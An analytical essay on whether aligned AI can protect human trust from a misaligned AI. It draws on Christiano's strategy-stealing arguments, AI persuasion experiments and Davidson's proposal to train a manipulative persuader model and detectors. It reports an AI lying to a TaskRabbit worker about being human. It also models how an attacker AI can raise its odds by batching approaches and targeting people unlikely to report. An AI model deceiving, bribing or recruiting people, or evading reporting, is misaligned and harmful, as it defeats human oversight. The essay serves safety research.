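# Can Aligned AI Protect Human Trust Before a Misaligned AI Exploits It?

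## What it would mean to pre-empt human persuadability

Some researchers who expect dangerous AI systems put part of their hope in safe ones. A dangerous system would need openings to gain power, such as insecure computers to run on or paid work to earn money from, and safe systems might use up or close those openings first. For example, if a safe AI finds and patches a flaw in a company's server today, any system that tries to exploit that flaw tomorrow will fail, however capable it is. But if the company also has a help-desk worker who can reset passwords, a convincing caller could still talk that worker into resetting one, and nobody knows how to make a comparable fix for a person. Whether anyone can protect people from persuasion in advance, and how, remains an open question.

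Help-desk workers who are too easily persuaded already cause trouble without any AI. Clorox sued its contractor Cognizant, alleging that a hacker had repeatedly got employees' passwords by phoning the service desk and asking for them (Insurance Journal, 2025). Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it only for limited help-desk services, not to manage cybersecurity.

### Aligned AI, free energy and pre-emption

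An aligned AI pursues what its users and developers intend. A misaligned AI is a capable system that pursues goals they did not intend and would reject. Capability is part of the definition because a weak system with strange goals is only a nuisance. The Cold Takes blog essay *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* attributes the danger to the combination of enough power to defeat humans and aims that humans did not choose.

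People can also do harm with AI tools that work as designed. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reviews research on persuasion by large language models. It distinguishes this "misuse" from misalignment, using the example of a criminal who generates fraudulent emails. Misuse can still teach us about misalignment, since someone who falls for a criminal's AI-written email would presumably fall for the same email from a misaligned system.

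In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI researcher Paul Christiano borrowed the term "free energy" for the unexploited opportunities that a misaligned AI could use to gain power quickly. The related strategy-stealing assumption is that whatever strategy such an AI could use to gain influence, humans can match it with an analogous one. Pre-emption means removing an opportunity before a misaligned AI can use it, and there are three ways to do that.

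Occupying a resource means taking it so that nobody else can use it. If aligned systems already do a firm's bookkeeping, a misaligned system cannot earn the fee for that work. This works for rival resources, such as processors or dollars, where one party's use leaves less for others. It is much less clear what occupying a person's trust would mean.

Hardening means making a person or system harder to exploit, as the server patch does. Hardening people would mean strengthening what psychologists call epistemic vigilance, the mental checks by which people judge sources and claims before accepting them. One possible method is inoculation, which exposes people to a weakened or explained form of a manipulative argument so that they resist the real one. Another is a trusted adviser, an AI system that a person relies on to check claims, warn of manipulation or recommend decisions. Either could go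 wrong by making people suspicious of everything. The useful skill is discernment, the ability to reject false claims while still accepting true ones.

Limiting means restricting the harm that one deceived or recruited person can do. If a bank requires two employees to approve a large transfer, a caller who fools one of them gets nothing. Limiting often takes the form of a verification procedure, a fixed check such as a call-back or a second approval that a request must pass however convincing it is. The check works only if people carry it out. Clorox's lawsuit describes such a rule, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet. Help-desk workers were to use a verification tool or, if it was down, ask for the caller's username and manager's name. Clorox's lawyers claim that the workers asked nothing, in which case the rule provided no protection.

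### Credulity, loyalty and recruitability

"Persuadable" covers at least three weaknesses. Credulity is readiness to believe a false claim. Loyalty is readiness to side with a party, and recruitability is readiness to carry out tasks for it. A person can have any of these without the others, though they often occur together.

*Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a case that combines two of them, credulity and recruitment. An AI system could not solve a CAPTCHA, a visual puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, so it hired a worker through the errand service Taskrabbit. The worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot. The system replied that it was a person with a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle. Another worker might never ask, or might hear the truth and take the job anyway because the fee is the same.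 That worker believes nothing false, so correcting false beliefs would not keep him from the job.

People can also become loyal to an AI without being deceived. Someone who has talked to the same chatbot every evening for two years may know that it is a program and that a company can alter it overnight, and still campaign against the company's decision to retire it. A fact-checker would have nothing to correct, because nobody has lied to her.

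So a defence that works against one weakness may do nothing against another. Accurate information helps the credulous person most. For the errand-runner, it matters more whether he can find out what his small task is part of, and whether that task could do much damage on its own. I expect loyalty to be the hardest of the three to write a rule about, since most loyalty is harmless and people value it.

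### Persuasion, manipulation and their neighbours

Persuasion means changing beliefs or choices through communication. Manipulation does this by bypassing or exploiting a person's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives an example from medical ethics. A doctor could convince a patient that a drug is worth taking, or she could make clear that she will be upset if he refuses, so that he agrees for the sake of the relationship but remains unconvinced about the drug. The ethicists who devised the example count the second approach as manipulation.

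Researchers disagree about exactly where manipulation begins. Jones and Bergen define a manipulator as someone who covertly exploits weak points in how a person decides. But nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure happen openly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Defining manipulation as trickery runs into the same problem, and defining it as pressure leaves out pure misdirection. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a chapter in a philosophical book on manipulation, raises the suspicion that no definition will capture it.

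Philosophers have not settled what counts as manipulation, so experimenters work with lists. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) counted eight kinds of cue in a model's replies, including appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. The dispute still matters in practice, because an adviser that exposes hidden tricks could help against covert manipulation but would reveal little to someone who already knows he is being nagged.

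Deception is the special case in which one party causes another to hold a false belief. In security, social engineering means getting access, money or information by deceiving people instead of breaking technical defences. It does not always require skill at persuasion. Clorox, for example, alleges in its complaint that the caller used no elaborate ploy.

Bribery and coercion belong next to these because they produce the same result in a different way. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Bribery is payment for breaking a duty, unlike the errand-runner's ordinary fee. Both change what a person stands to gain or lose and can leave the person's reasoning intact. A clerk who sells a password for $5,000 may understand the bargain completely. The philosopher Joel Feinberg, whom the Stanford entry quotes, arranged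 such techniques on a spectrum of force, from compulsion through manipulation and persuasion to enticement and simple requests.

Bribery also depends on the ordinary kind of free energy, because a misaligned AI needs money to pay people. If aligned systems already do the work it could have earned that money from, it can bribe fewer people. Occupying that work might therefore give people a little indirect protection, even if nobody can occupy trust itself. It would not protect against people who help the misaligned AI without being paid.

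### Changing a belief and getting an act

*Manipulation in politics* (Noggle, 2021) describes manipulation as a way of getting a person to do something they were not initially inclined to do. Much of the research on AI persuasion has measured what people believe rather than what they do, usually by asking them to rate a statement before and after a conversation. That is the right measure for some threats, such as a system that would need lasting beliefs for a population to tolerate it for years. But a caller trying to get a password from a help desk worker needs the worker to act only once, and it doesn't matter to him what the worker thinks an hour later.

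If changes in people's beliefs and actions went together, a study of beliefs could stand in for a study of acts. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, with 14,779 adults in the UK. Participants talked with an AI model for about seven minutes on average. The model tried to get the treatment groups to sign a real petition, on nuclear disarmament or animal welfare for instance, and talked with the control group about something neutral. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website and entered their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

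The researchers then found that the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first study, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second study, it was 0.18. These samples are small enough to miss a moderate link, but other results in the paper also suggest that the two effects are largely separate. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of the eight for getting signatures. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already had. Hackenburg and colleagues compare this to the distinction in politics between persuading opponents and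 mobilising sympathisers.

The Google DeepMind study suggests a different kind of gap, between changing people's beliefs and changing their actions. In its health task, participants compared two invented food supplements. When the experimenters told the model to use manipulative cues, it got more people to switch their preference than a set of static information cards did. But Akbulut and colleagues detected no significant difference in whether people would give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement or ask to consult a health adviser.

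Efforts to pre-empt persuasion therefore need separate tests of whether they protect people's beliefs and whether they protect their behaviour. Training that leaves people with more accurate beliefs may or may not stop them from handing over a password. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) treats the step from attitudes to behaviour as a separate question, and compares an AI model with professional canvassers at raising donations of real money.

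### What each kind of evidence can settle

Theory is the easiest kind of evidence to produce and the only kind available for systems that do not exist yet. It can establish whether a conclusion follows from its assumptions, for instance whether an argument about computing power also applies to trust, but it is poor at estimating quantities. In his post, Christiano responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI, whom he reads as expecting AI systems to be very good at manipulating humans by the time they could act decisively in the world. Christiano argues that developers train systems mainly for research and development, and he "very weakly" expects their comparative advantage to lie there. Both positions are coherent, but a bank could not use either to estimate how often its staff would give in to manipulation.

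By randomly assigning people to an AI conversation or to something else, researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the conversation. But these experiments are artificial. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants to sit through the exchange, and they caution that such attention may be hard to get elsewhere and that signing a petition takes little effort. Researchers also can't ethically run the experiments that would matter most, in which someone suffers a real loss. In the DeepMind study's public-policy task, participants could donate to a non-profit that the experimenters had invented. To keep participants from finding this out, the experimenters forbade them to leave the browser window. This was a sensible precaution, but it also removed a person's most ordinary defence, which is to look something up. The result may therefore overstate how persuasive the same model would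 be with someone free to check.

Usage logs and surveys of deployed systems can show how people behave outside experiments, over months instead of minutes. This makes them the natural way to study loyalty, which takes time to develop. But they seldom reveal cause. If heavy users of a chatbot are also lonely, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought it out.

A case report can show that something is possible but not how often it happens, and its facts may be in dispute, as they are between Clorox and Cognizant. Organisational records come closer to a rate, because an organisation can count the attempts its staff reported, the payments a second check stopped and the payments that got through. These records are probably the best evidence available on limiting, since they cover real money and real procedures. But they describe past attackers, nearly all of them human,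 and include only the deceptions the organisation noticed. Unnoticed deceptions would be a bigger problem with a misaligned AI. Cold Takes warns that such a system would look for whatever behaviour hides the risk, so its most successful deceptions would be the least likely to appear in the records.

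## The argument that trust cannot be occupied like compute or money

Christiano used the phrase "free energy" in an argument about how people could get through the arrival of dangerous AI. Yudkowsky had written about a "pivotal act", a single drastic step by which the owners of a powerful aligned AI would stop everyone else from building a misaligned one, such as melting every unapproved AI chip on the planet. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano calls the idea misguided and expects aligned systems to lower the risk through many smaller contributions. They could speed up alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that the danger is real, and consume free energy before a misaligned AI does.

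In the comments he explained what consuming free energy would involve. Aligned systems could take the jobs that misaligned ones would have done. They could make computers very hard to hack or, if that failed, ensure that an aligned AI got into any vulnerable machine first. They could also improve military and police technology until a misaligned AI had no significant advantage in a fight. Taking jobs and getting into vulnerable machines first are both kinds of occupying, while securing software is hardening.

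This list does not include persuadable people, though Christiano separately hopes that AI will help people identify the main risks and think about them better. He may have left persuadable people out because he leans towards expecting AI systems to be better at research than at manipulation. He argues that many systems can work on research together, whereas manipulation often involves a single system trying to win a debate. He adds that humans should be easier to beat at research because it is a very unnatural activity for human minds. If he is right, aligned systems will have some time to protect people before anyone meets a superhuman persuader, though the extra time will only help if defenders know how to use it. But he thinks AI systems could easily turn out to be better at manipulation than at research.

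One reader who replied to the list agreed that a more efficient stock market leaves less money for a misaligned AI to make, and that better security leaves it fewer computers to steal. But the reader worried that defenders have to do a great deal of work for each unit of extra safety, because an intelligent adversary attacks the weakest link rather than a random one. Suppose a company trains 95 of its 100 help-desk workers never to give in, but the other five always do. A caller who reaches a worker at random succeeds 5% of the time, while one who knows which five to ask for succeeds every time.

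The same reader pointed out that existing defences reflect what existing attackers want. Great powers spy on each other, so they have built good protection against spies. None of them wants to release a plague that kills everyone, so they may not have built protection against that. The point also applies to individuals. Banks teach their staff to be suspicious of urgent payment requests because thieves want money. Few human criminals would ask a laboratory technician to leave an AI experiment running over the weekend, so the technician has probably never practised refusing such a request.

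In *Work on Security Instead of Friendliness?*, a programmer who had similar hopes for security work describes writing an open-source cryptography library, partly to protect people against something like the hostile superintelligence in a Vernor Vinge novel. He later stopped believing that security was the best route to a good future, and the first reason he gives is that its economics look very unfavourable.

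### Matching a strategy

One way to beat a rival is to use up an opportunity, and another is to match whatever the rival does with it. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) imagines a world in which misaligned AI controls 1% of all resources and humans control the other 99%, and asks whether humans can expect to keep about 99% of the influence over the long-run future. Jessica Taylor had argued that they can. Suppose the humans split into 99 groups, each as good at gathering influence as the AI is. The situation is then symmetrical, so all 100 parties can expect equal shares, which leaves the humans with about 99% in total.

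The symmetry holds only if the human groups can do as well as the AI with the same resources. The strategy-stealing assumption is that they can, and specifically that a group of humans of similar size can capture a similar amount of flexible influence. People have flexible influence if they can decide later how to use it. Christiano needs the influence to be flexible because people do not yet know what they want in the long run, while a misaligned AI may have a fixed goal from the start.

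"Stealing" is a term from game theory and involves no theft. As Christiano explained to Wei Dai, the most persistent critic in the comments, the aligned AI would use whatever procedure its rival used to find its strategy, so it doesn't have to watch the rival and imitate it. The idea works best for money and similar resources, because an aligned AI can do exactly what a misaligned one would do to get rich and put the proceeds in a different bank account.

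Another commenter on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden, noted that Taylor's argument applies to zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. Control of the world's existing processors is roughly zero-sum, since if humans hold 99% of them, the AI holds at most 1%. Trust isn't limited in this way. Even if 99% of people trust an aligned AI, all of them might trust a misaligned one as well.

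Christiano thinks the assumption is not really true, but close enough that people can act as if it were and then study the exceptions. He lists eleven exceptions and worries most about the failure to align AI at all. Two of the others involve persuasion.

Christiano calls one of them persuasion as fragility. Suppose an aligned AI takes its goals from "whatever Paul wants". An enemy could redirect that AI by changing what Paul wants, without breaking into it or killing him. Paul could protect himself by talking to other people only under tightly controlled conditions, but he may not be willing to live like that. Christiano compares this with physical threats such as an engineered plague. He suggests that people might be fairly happy to isolate themselves physically from anything frightening, but would lose much more by cutting off contact with other humans.

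The other is asymmetric persuasion. Some ideas may be easier to sell than others. Christiano's example is a world in which people will more readily accept a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than a set of subtle and complicated values. Anyone who holds the simple ideology can then spread it by persuasion, and people with subtler values have no equivalent method. He considers this more important than the fragility problem because it could arise before AI becomes very powerful. He still endorses some kinds of argument and deliberation. He has some sympathy for future people whose views change because of better arguments, but not for someone converted by an argument that a computer found through brute-force search.

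The help-desk caller has an even greater advantage than the ideologue, because he needs only one person to comply once, while the defender needs everyone to refuse every time, including in situations nobody has thought of yet. It is hard to say what the defender's analogous strategy would be.

### When the user makes the mistake

Wei Dai, whom Christiano credits with emphasising the asymmetry problem, raised a more general difficulty in the comments. Human users make all kinds of mistakes that an ideal strategist would not. An aligned AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than a system that understands its user's real goals and pursues them with superhuman skill, especially when misaligned systems can exploit the mistakes.

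An AI would defer to people's mistakes because many researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, which means that they accept correction from people. Wei Dai quotes a definition from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation, in which a corrigible system tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to change it or switch it off, and does not try to manipulate or deceive them. This makes AI safer because it lets people fix a system they have built badly. But it also lets someone who has fallen for a lie wrongly correct an AI that has not.

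Christiano answered that he had in mind an AI that follows broad instructions, such as "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it", rather than narrow ones, such as "start a car company". He also wants the AI to go by what its user would prefer on reflection. If user and AI both understand that a rival is gathering more useful resources, the AI should see that its user would want it to do the same.

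Wei Dai was not convinced, and compared the situation to playing chess against a superhuman program. A player may know that the program is building a better position, but can't do anything about it without handing every decision to a program of their own that plays directly to win.

The disagreement about persuasion is over what an AI should do when its owner has already been fooled. Suppose a woman has spent a month talking to a charming misaligned system and now tells her own assistant to send it her savings. An assistant that obeys her helps the fraud. If it considers what she would want on reflection, it might warn her or delay the payment, which most people would probably welcome. But an assistant allowed to overrule her whenever it thinks she has been manipulated has a great deal of power over her, and she would have trouble telling a sincere refusal from a self-serving one. Neither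 Christiano nor Wei Dai settles when an assistant should overrule its owner.

The savings example also shows that occupying money or compute gives less protection than it seems to, because the owners can still give these resources away. Even if 99% of the world's processors were occupied, the people who decide what runs on them could let a misaligned AI use them. Christiano says in the comments that he is particularly concerned about people handing their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. The AI then wouldn't need to hack or do paid work to get them.

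### Distrust of the good systems

People can also trust an aligned AI too little. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that good artificial general intelligences (AGIs), systems with broad abilities at or above the human level, would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. One reason is that attacking is often easier than defending, and another is that people would not trust the good systems enough.

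A comment under Christiano's 2022 post makes a similar case. People might refuse to let even an aligned AI secure their nuclear weapons systems, whereas an out-of-control AI would not wait for permission. Laws and norms hold the defender back too. If the only protection against self-replicating nanobots were other nanobots that spread across national borders and harmed wildlife, people might never release them. The two sides may also have different goals. No human wants to strip the oxygen from the atmosphere, but an out-of-control AI might, and preventing this could be much harder than doing it.

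Much the same holds for persuasion. An out-of-control system can lie, threaten, impersonate a relative or pay someone to commit a crime, while an aligned system is mostly limited to telling the truth. Its warnings help only if people believe them. Trust in AI is therefore awkward to promote, because people have to trust aligned systems enough to listen to them, but someone used to following an AI's advice may also follow a misaligned AI that claims to be the same system.

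Byrnes doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would be enough. The other options he considers are extreme, and he thinks people are unlikely to carry them out. One is to use friendly AGIs that are not corrigible, so that they could act against bad ones without human approval. That would avoid the delays caused by distrust and deal with Wei Dai's problem, but people could no longer correct the defender if it turned out to be less friendly than its builders thought.

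### The argument step by step

These writers supply most of the pieces of an argument that aligned AI cannot occupy human trust. Assembled, it goes like this:

1. Giving trust to one party does not use it up, so a person who trusts an aligned AI can still trust a misaligned one.
2. People can withdraw their trust, or transfer it to someone else.
3. The people themselves change. New ones arrive, and the old ones come to want different things.
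4. An aligned AI could try to get around all this by manipulating people before a rival does, but then it would no longer be aligned.

If all of this is right, aligned systems cannot remove a misaligned AI's opportunity to exploit trust by reaching people first. They would have to make people harder to manipulate, limit the damage that one person can do, or stop the attacker.

**Giving trust does not use it up**, so it is not a rival resource like processors or dollars. Clorox alleges that its hacker repeatedly got passwords from the same service desk. If a well-meaning AI had phoned that desk on Monday and talked a worker into a reset, the worker would have been just as willing to do another on Tuesday, and perhaps more so because the request now seemed normal.

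Some things that surround trust are rival, however. Time someone spends talking to one chatbot can't be spent talking to another. A careful finance director keeps a careless person out of the post. Someone with a well-paid job has less reason to run errands for a stranger. Loyalty is also more exclusive than belief, at least in an open conflict, since a soldier can't fight for both sides. So aligned systems could reduce a misaligned AI's access to people by taking up their time and filling important posts. But an attacker may need only a few minutes of a person's time, and almost everyone can spare that. In the British petition experiments, conversations of about seven minutes substantially raised the signing rate.

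Aligned systems also can't occupy every kind of job. If a misaligned AI offers a clerk $5,000 for a password, a law-abiding AI can't compete by buying the password first. It can pay the clerk more for honest work, which makes the bribe less tempting, but the clerk can still accept it.

People can withdraw trust. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression* points out that a human army depends on morale and trust in its leaders, and can mutiny. An army of aligned AGIs would not be able to mutiny. Owners can lose computers too, but normally someone has to take them, and the loss can be detected. A person can change sides without moving anything, and the party she leaves may not find out for months.

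Early commitments often last, which weakens the claim that trust can always be won away. People keep the same bank for decades and stay in the religion they grew up in. An aligned AI that earned a good reputation early might keep most of its users simply because they saw no reason to leave, and this could be quite valuable. But protecting a large population requires commitments to last in nearly everyone, and an attacker would look for the people most likely to abandon theirs.

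People should also be able to withdraw their trust, because they may be wrong about which AI is aligned. If they could not abandon a system they trusted, its rivals could not exploit them, but they would have no defense if that system turned out to be misaligned.

The protection that training provides fades as workers leave. If a third of a help desk's workers leave each year, only about 30% of those who took a training course will still be there after three years. Companies replace their servers too, but they can copy a software patch to a new machine in seconds, whereas new workers have to learn from the beginning. Organisations do manage this, through induction courses and habits that newcomers pick up from colleagues, so turnover makes protection harder to maintain but not impossible.

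Christiano describes changing values between generations as the most obvious and important way strategy-stealing has failed historically. A 16th-century noble with very specific wishes for the future had no reliable way to make his descendants share them. Christiano isn't very worried about this, partly because he thinks later generations may be wiser. He also sees a good chance that machines will make most decisions within about 60 years of his writing. If so, an attacker would have fewer human decisions to influence, but the people who still made decisions would be more important targets.

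**Manipulating people first would defeat the purpose.** An AI might block a misaligned rival very effectively by making everyone so emotionally dependent on it that no other system could win them over. But its users never intended it to do that to them, so from their point of view it would itself be misaligned. MIRI's definition of corrigibility also forbids a system to manipulate its programmers. The users' later approval would not justify the manipulation, because the manipulation was meant to produce that approval.

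An aligned AI can still protect people without occupying their trust. It can argue honestly, teach people about common tricks and warn them when it sees one. It can also accept restrictions that people choose for themselves. For example, a man who knows he gives in to flattery might ask his assistant to hold every message from a stranger until the next morning. Teaching is a form of hardening, and the overnight delay limits what a single conversation can lead to.

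Scruples put the aligned AI at a disadvantage. Christiano makes the more general point that an agent that doesn't care how it gets its resources could pull ahead of one that does. He thinks strong scruples about this would probably break the strategy-stealing assumption, unless the majority can agree to crush anyone who behaves unscrupulously.

That exception is the best answer to the argument. Christiano notes that a large coalition of humans does not have to copy a minority's strategy, because it can stop the minority from carrying it out. People defend themselves against fraud by making it illegal, tracing the payments and arresting people, not by defrauding the criminals first. If a majority could find a misaligned AI and shut it down as soon as it began recruiting, it would matter much less that some people were willing recruits. The argument shows that occupying trust won't work, but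 it doesn't show that people can't be defended, which depends largely on whether anyone notices the recruiting in time.

### How much a few people matter

A 99.9% share of human trust may protect people less than a 99.9% share of compute. If aligned systems hold 99.9% of the world's compute, a misaligned rival has at most 0.1%, which for most purposes lets it do about a thousandth as much work. But if aligned systems hold the loyalty of 99.9% of a city of a million people, 1,000 possible recruits remain, and a misaligned AI may need only one of them, if it is the right person.

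The comparison exaggerates the contrast in two ways. A thousandth of the world's compute could be enough if the misaligned AI only needs to keep itself running. And most of the 1,000 people will be of little use to it. If one person in 10,000 has access to something important, and access is unrelated to loyalty, there is only about a 10% chance that any of the 1,000 has it. On the other hand, the comparison wrongly treats the 999,000 loyal people as safe. A loyal employee may reset a password because he thinks he is helping his employer.

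A second calculation deals with the number of people an attacker can try. Let p be the probability that any one person yields when approached. Each person refuses with probability 1 − p, so the probability that all n people refuse is (1 − p)^n. The probability that at least one yields is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If an attacker approaches 1,000 people who each have a one-in-1,000 chance of yielding, the chance that at least one yields is 63%. If training cuts each person's chance to one in 10,000, the total falls to 9.5%, but the attacker can bring it back to 63% by approaching 10,000 people. To keep the risk at 1% with only 1,000 people, each person's chance of yielding would have to be about one in 100,000. It is hard to imagine a training course that could achieve this, or an experiment large enough to confirm that it had.

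The formula holds only if everyone has the same chance of yielding and people's responses are independent. People differ in how likely they are to yield, and for a given average, these differences make an attacker more likely to succeed. If 999 people in a group of 1,000 never yield and one always does, the average chance is still one in 1,000, but an attacker who tries everyone is certain to find the weakest link and succeed.

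The defender usually benefits when people's responses depend on each other. Suppose a trick has a one-in-1,000 chance of working on everybody and otherwise works on nobody. Then the attacker's chance of success is 0.1% however many people it approaches. A misaligned AI could invent new tricks, so this protection is unreliable. Still, the 63% figure comes from one convenient assumption about how people differ and how their responses are related, so it is not a forecast.

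Unlike the first two calculations, the third allows failed attempts to hurt the attacker. Suppose that the AI approaches people one at a time, that each person who refuses reports the approach with probability q, and that a single report ends the campaign. Each approach then has three possible outcomes. The person yields, with probability p, and the attacker wins. The person refuses and reports the approach, with probability (1 − p)q, and the attacker loses. Otherwise, the person refuses and says nothing, and the attacker moves on to someone else in the same position as before.

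Only the first two outcomes end the campaign, so the attacker's overall chance of success is the share of those endings in which someone yields:

p / (p + (1 − p)q).

The table gives the results, next to those for an attacker who can try 1,000 people without any risk of a report.

| Chance that one person yields | 1,000 people, no reports | 1% of refusals reported | 10% of refusals reported |
|---|---|---|---|
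| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 1% | 0.1% |

Even if only one in 100 people who refuse reports the approach, the attacker's chance of success falls from 63% to about 9%, and the campaign lasts about 91 approaches on average. If one in ten reports it, the average falls to about ten.

The formula also no longer depends on the number of people. If nobody reports the attacker, each additional person is another opportunity for it, so a larger population is more dangerous. When people do report, an additional person might yield but is much more likely to refuse and may raise the alarm. The risk depends roughly on the ratio of p to q. Making people ten times more likely to report therefore reduces the risk about as much as making them ten times harder to persuade, and it may be much easier. Trials with employees can measure how often people report.

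A defence based on reporting also doesn't need everyone to be wise. A gullible colleague is less of a danger if the attacker is likely to first approach someone who would report it. Unlike patching a server, which removes the flaw, this defence leaves the gullible person as gullible as before and relies on other people to protect him.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that the attacker works on one person at a time, which fits a human con artist better than a misaligned AI that could run many conversations at once. Suppose the AI approaches people in batches of 100, and no report takes effect until the whole batch has responded. If each person has a one-in-1,000 chance of yielding and a 10% chance of reporting, the AI's chance of success rises from 1% to about 9.5%. Better reporting then achieves little, because the AI has already made 100 attempts before anyone acts on the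 first report. The speed of the response therefore matters as much as people's willingness to report. Requiring a delay before anyone can act on an unusual request would also help, because it would give reports time to take effect.

An attacker can also choose approaches that people are unlikely to report. A chatbot that spends weeks being friendly and then asks a small favour may be refused without arousing suspicion. A bribe is easier to recognise, but someone who was tempted by it may be too embarrassed to mention it. So q depends on the attacker's skill as well as the public's vigilance. The two probabilities may also not be independent, because the people most likely to yield could be the least likely to report the attempt. A misaligned AI would have good reason to start with those people.

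The most doubtful assumption is that one report ends the campaign. If an employee tells the security team about a strange caller, the team can block the number and warn the rest of the staff. That ends the campaign against one company, at least for a while, but an AI with copies on many computers can contact another company an hour later under another name. Christiano's majority can stop a minority only if separate reports reach someone who can see that they concern the same AI and has the means to shut it down.

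## Proposals for using AI to protect human judgement, and the arguments against them

Even if nobody can occupy human trust, aligned AI could help people judge whom to trust. *Let's use AI to harden human defenses against AI manipulation* (Davidson, 2023) proposes having AI systems search for weaknesses in human judgement, so that people can learn to guard against them before a misaligned AI finds them. Companies secure their software in a similar way, by paying people to break in and then fixing the flaws that let them in.

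He wants this for two reasons. The first is that a misaligned AI might try to take power by manipulating people. The second is that developers train many AI systems using people's ratings of their answers, so a system that manipulates its raters earns a reward and learns to do it again.

### Finding the weaknesses first

The work starts in a secure computing environment because it first produces an AI that is good at manipulating people. Developers train this "persuader" to convince volunteers of various statements, and it may manipulate them if that works better than honest argument. The developers already know which statements are true, so they can tell when it has misled someone.

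A second AI, the analyser, studies the conversations and lists the methods the persuader used. It must describe each method clearly enough for a person, given time and some help, to tell whether a text contains it. Developers then train "detectors", more limited AIs that recognise the listed methods. People can check random samples of the detectors' work, because they can recognise every listed method themselves.

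A detector could monitor a chatbot's conversations and warn the user, or help someone judge an argument between two AIs. Developers could also use it in training to penalise other models for manipulating people. People could learn from the list directly, and Davidson suggests designing training programmes around it and testing whether they make people less vulnerable.

Within each generation of AI, developers would run the process several times. In the second round, the volunteers would have a detector to help them, so the persuader would have to find new methods, which the detector would then learn to recognise. This would continue until the persuader stopped finding new methods. Developers would then release an ordinary model of the same generation and a detector trained on all the persuader's methods, but not the persuader itself. Davidson hopes this will keep defenders ahead, unless an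 ordinary model invents a method that the persuader missed despite being rewarded for looking.

The choice of volunteers also matters. In the easy version, paid online workers judge a fixed list of statements about subjects such as science or history. Davidson prefers a harder version, in which the persuader tries to convince people who supervise AI systems, using claims like those they assess every day, and ideally without their knowing that deception has become more likely. A bank that wanted to protect its payments staff would presumably also learn more from the harder version, since a clerk who can spot false claims about history may still approve a fake invoice.

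Detectors could also report odds. Davidson imagines one reporting that, in similar contexts, deceptive AIs use a certain form of argument three times as often as truthful ones. This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If 1% of an adviser's arguments are deceptive, such a warning raises the probability that the flagged argument is deceptive to only about 3%. Three independent warnings of the same strength would raise it to about 21%. Because most flagged arguments would be honest, a user who rejected them all would lose a lot of good advice, and one who got used to false alarms might ignore a correct warning.

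Davidson lists many limits himself. Some methods may work only in one context, or be too subtle for people to understand. An AI can also mislead by leaving things out. Searching a single message won't reveal this, but comparing the AI's answers across many topics might. A misaligned persuader might guess the exercise's purpose and deliberately perform badly. Experiments with people also take time, and a cautious company with a three-month lead over its rivals might not have enough.

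Checking random samples can also miss rare manipulation. If an AI manipulates people in 1% of cases, reviewers who investigate 100 randomly chosen cases have a 63% chance of finding at least one instance. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance falls to 9.5%. Davidson points out that 1,000 deceptions in a million tasks could be enough to do great harm, and that a sample of 100 would probably miss them.

He guesses that the method might let people supervise AIs trained with 100 times more effective compute than they could otherwise manage, counting better algorithms as well as more processors. He doubts that it would work on an AI with "IQ 400". So the method could give defenders time to find a better one. He thinks the benefits could be fairly large or very small, and that only experiments can show which.

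### Dangerous findings

In the comments under Davidson's post, RogerDearnaley objects that a successful search would give people powerful methods of deception. He would not want criminals, autocrats or advertising executives, among many others, to have them, and he has trouble thinking of anyone he would trust with them. He compares the project to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make a virus more dangerous to study it. If anyone did carry out the search, he thinks it might be best to note how hard the methods were to find and then destroy the results.

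A software company can repair a flaw on millions of machines before disclosing it, but nobody has found a way to teach people to resist a method without telling them something about it. The lessons would take years to reach everyone. As RogerDearnaley says, the method stays dangerous until everyone has had the training or installed the protective software. Davidson also wants methods that people can understand, and those are presumably the ones that criminals could most easily copy.

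Detectors avoid part of this problem. A phone company could install one on every customer's phone without explaining what it looks for. But the customers would be no harder to fool than before, and anyone who could switch off or imitate the detector could reach them.

RogerDearnaley partly answers his own objection by pointing out that humans have been deceiving each other, and resisting deception, for as long as they have had complex language. If evolution has made them reasonably good at resisting deceivers of about their own ability, any method that works extremely well probably takes superhuman skill to discover or apply. A search with a model of roughly human ability would then find little. A more capable model might find methods that only another AI could carry out.

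David Johnston, another commenter, thinks the proposal would be most useful against large-scale deception, but he would first want to know whether the research would create deceptive technologies that nobody would otherwise have developed. That depends on who else is trying to develop them. An AI company with hundreds of millions of users can already see which replies keep people talking or change their minds, and so could a misaligned AI inside that company. A leak of the research would help a lone fraudster much more, because he has no such data.

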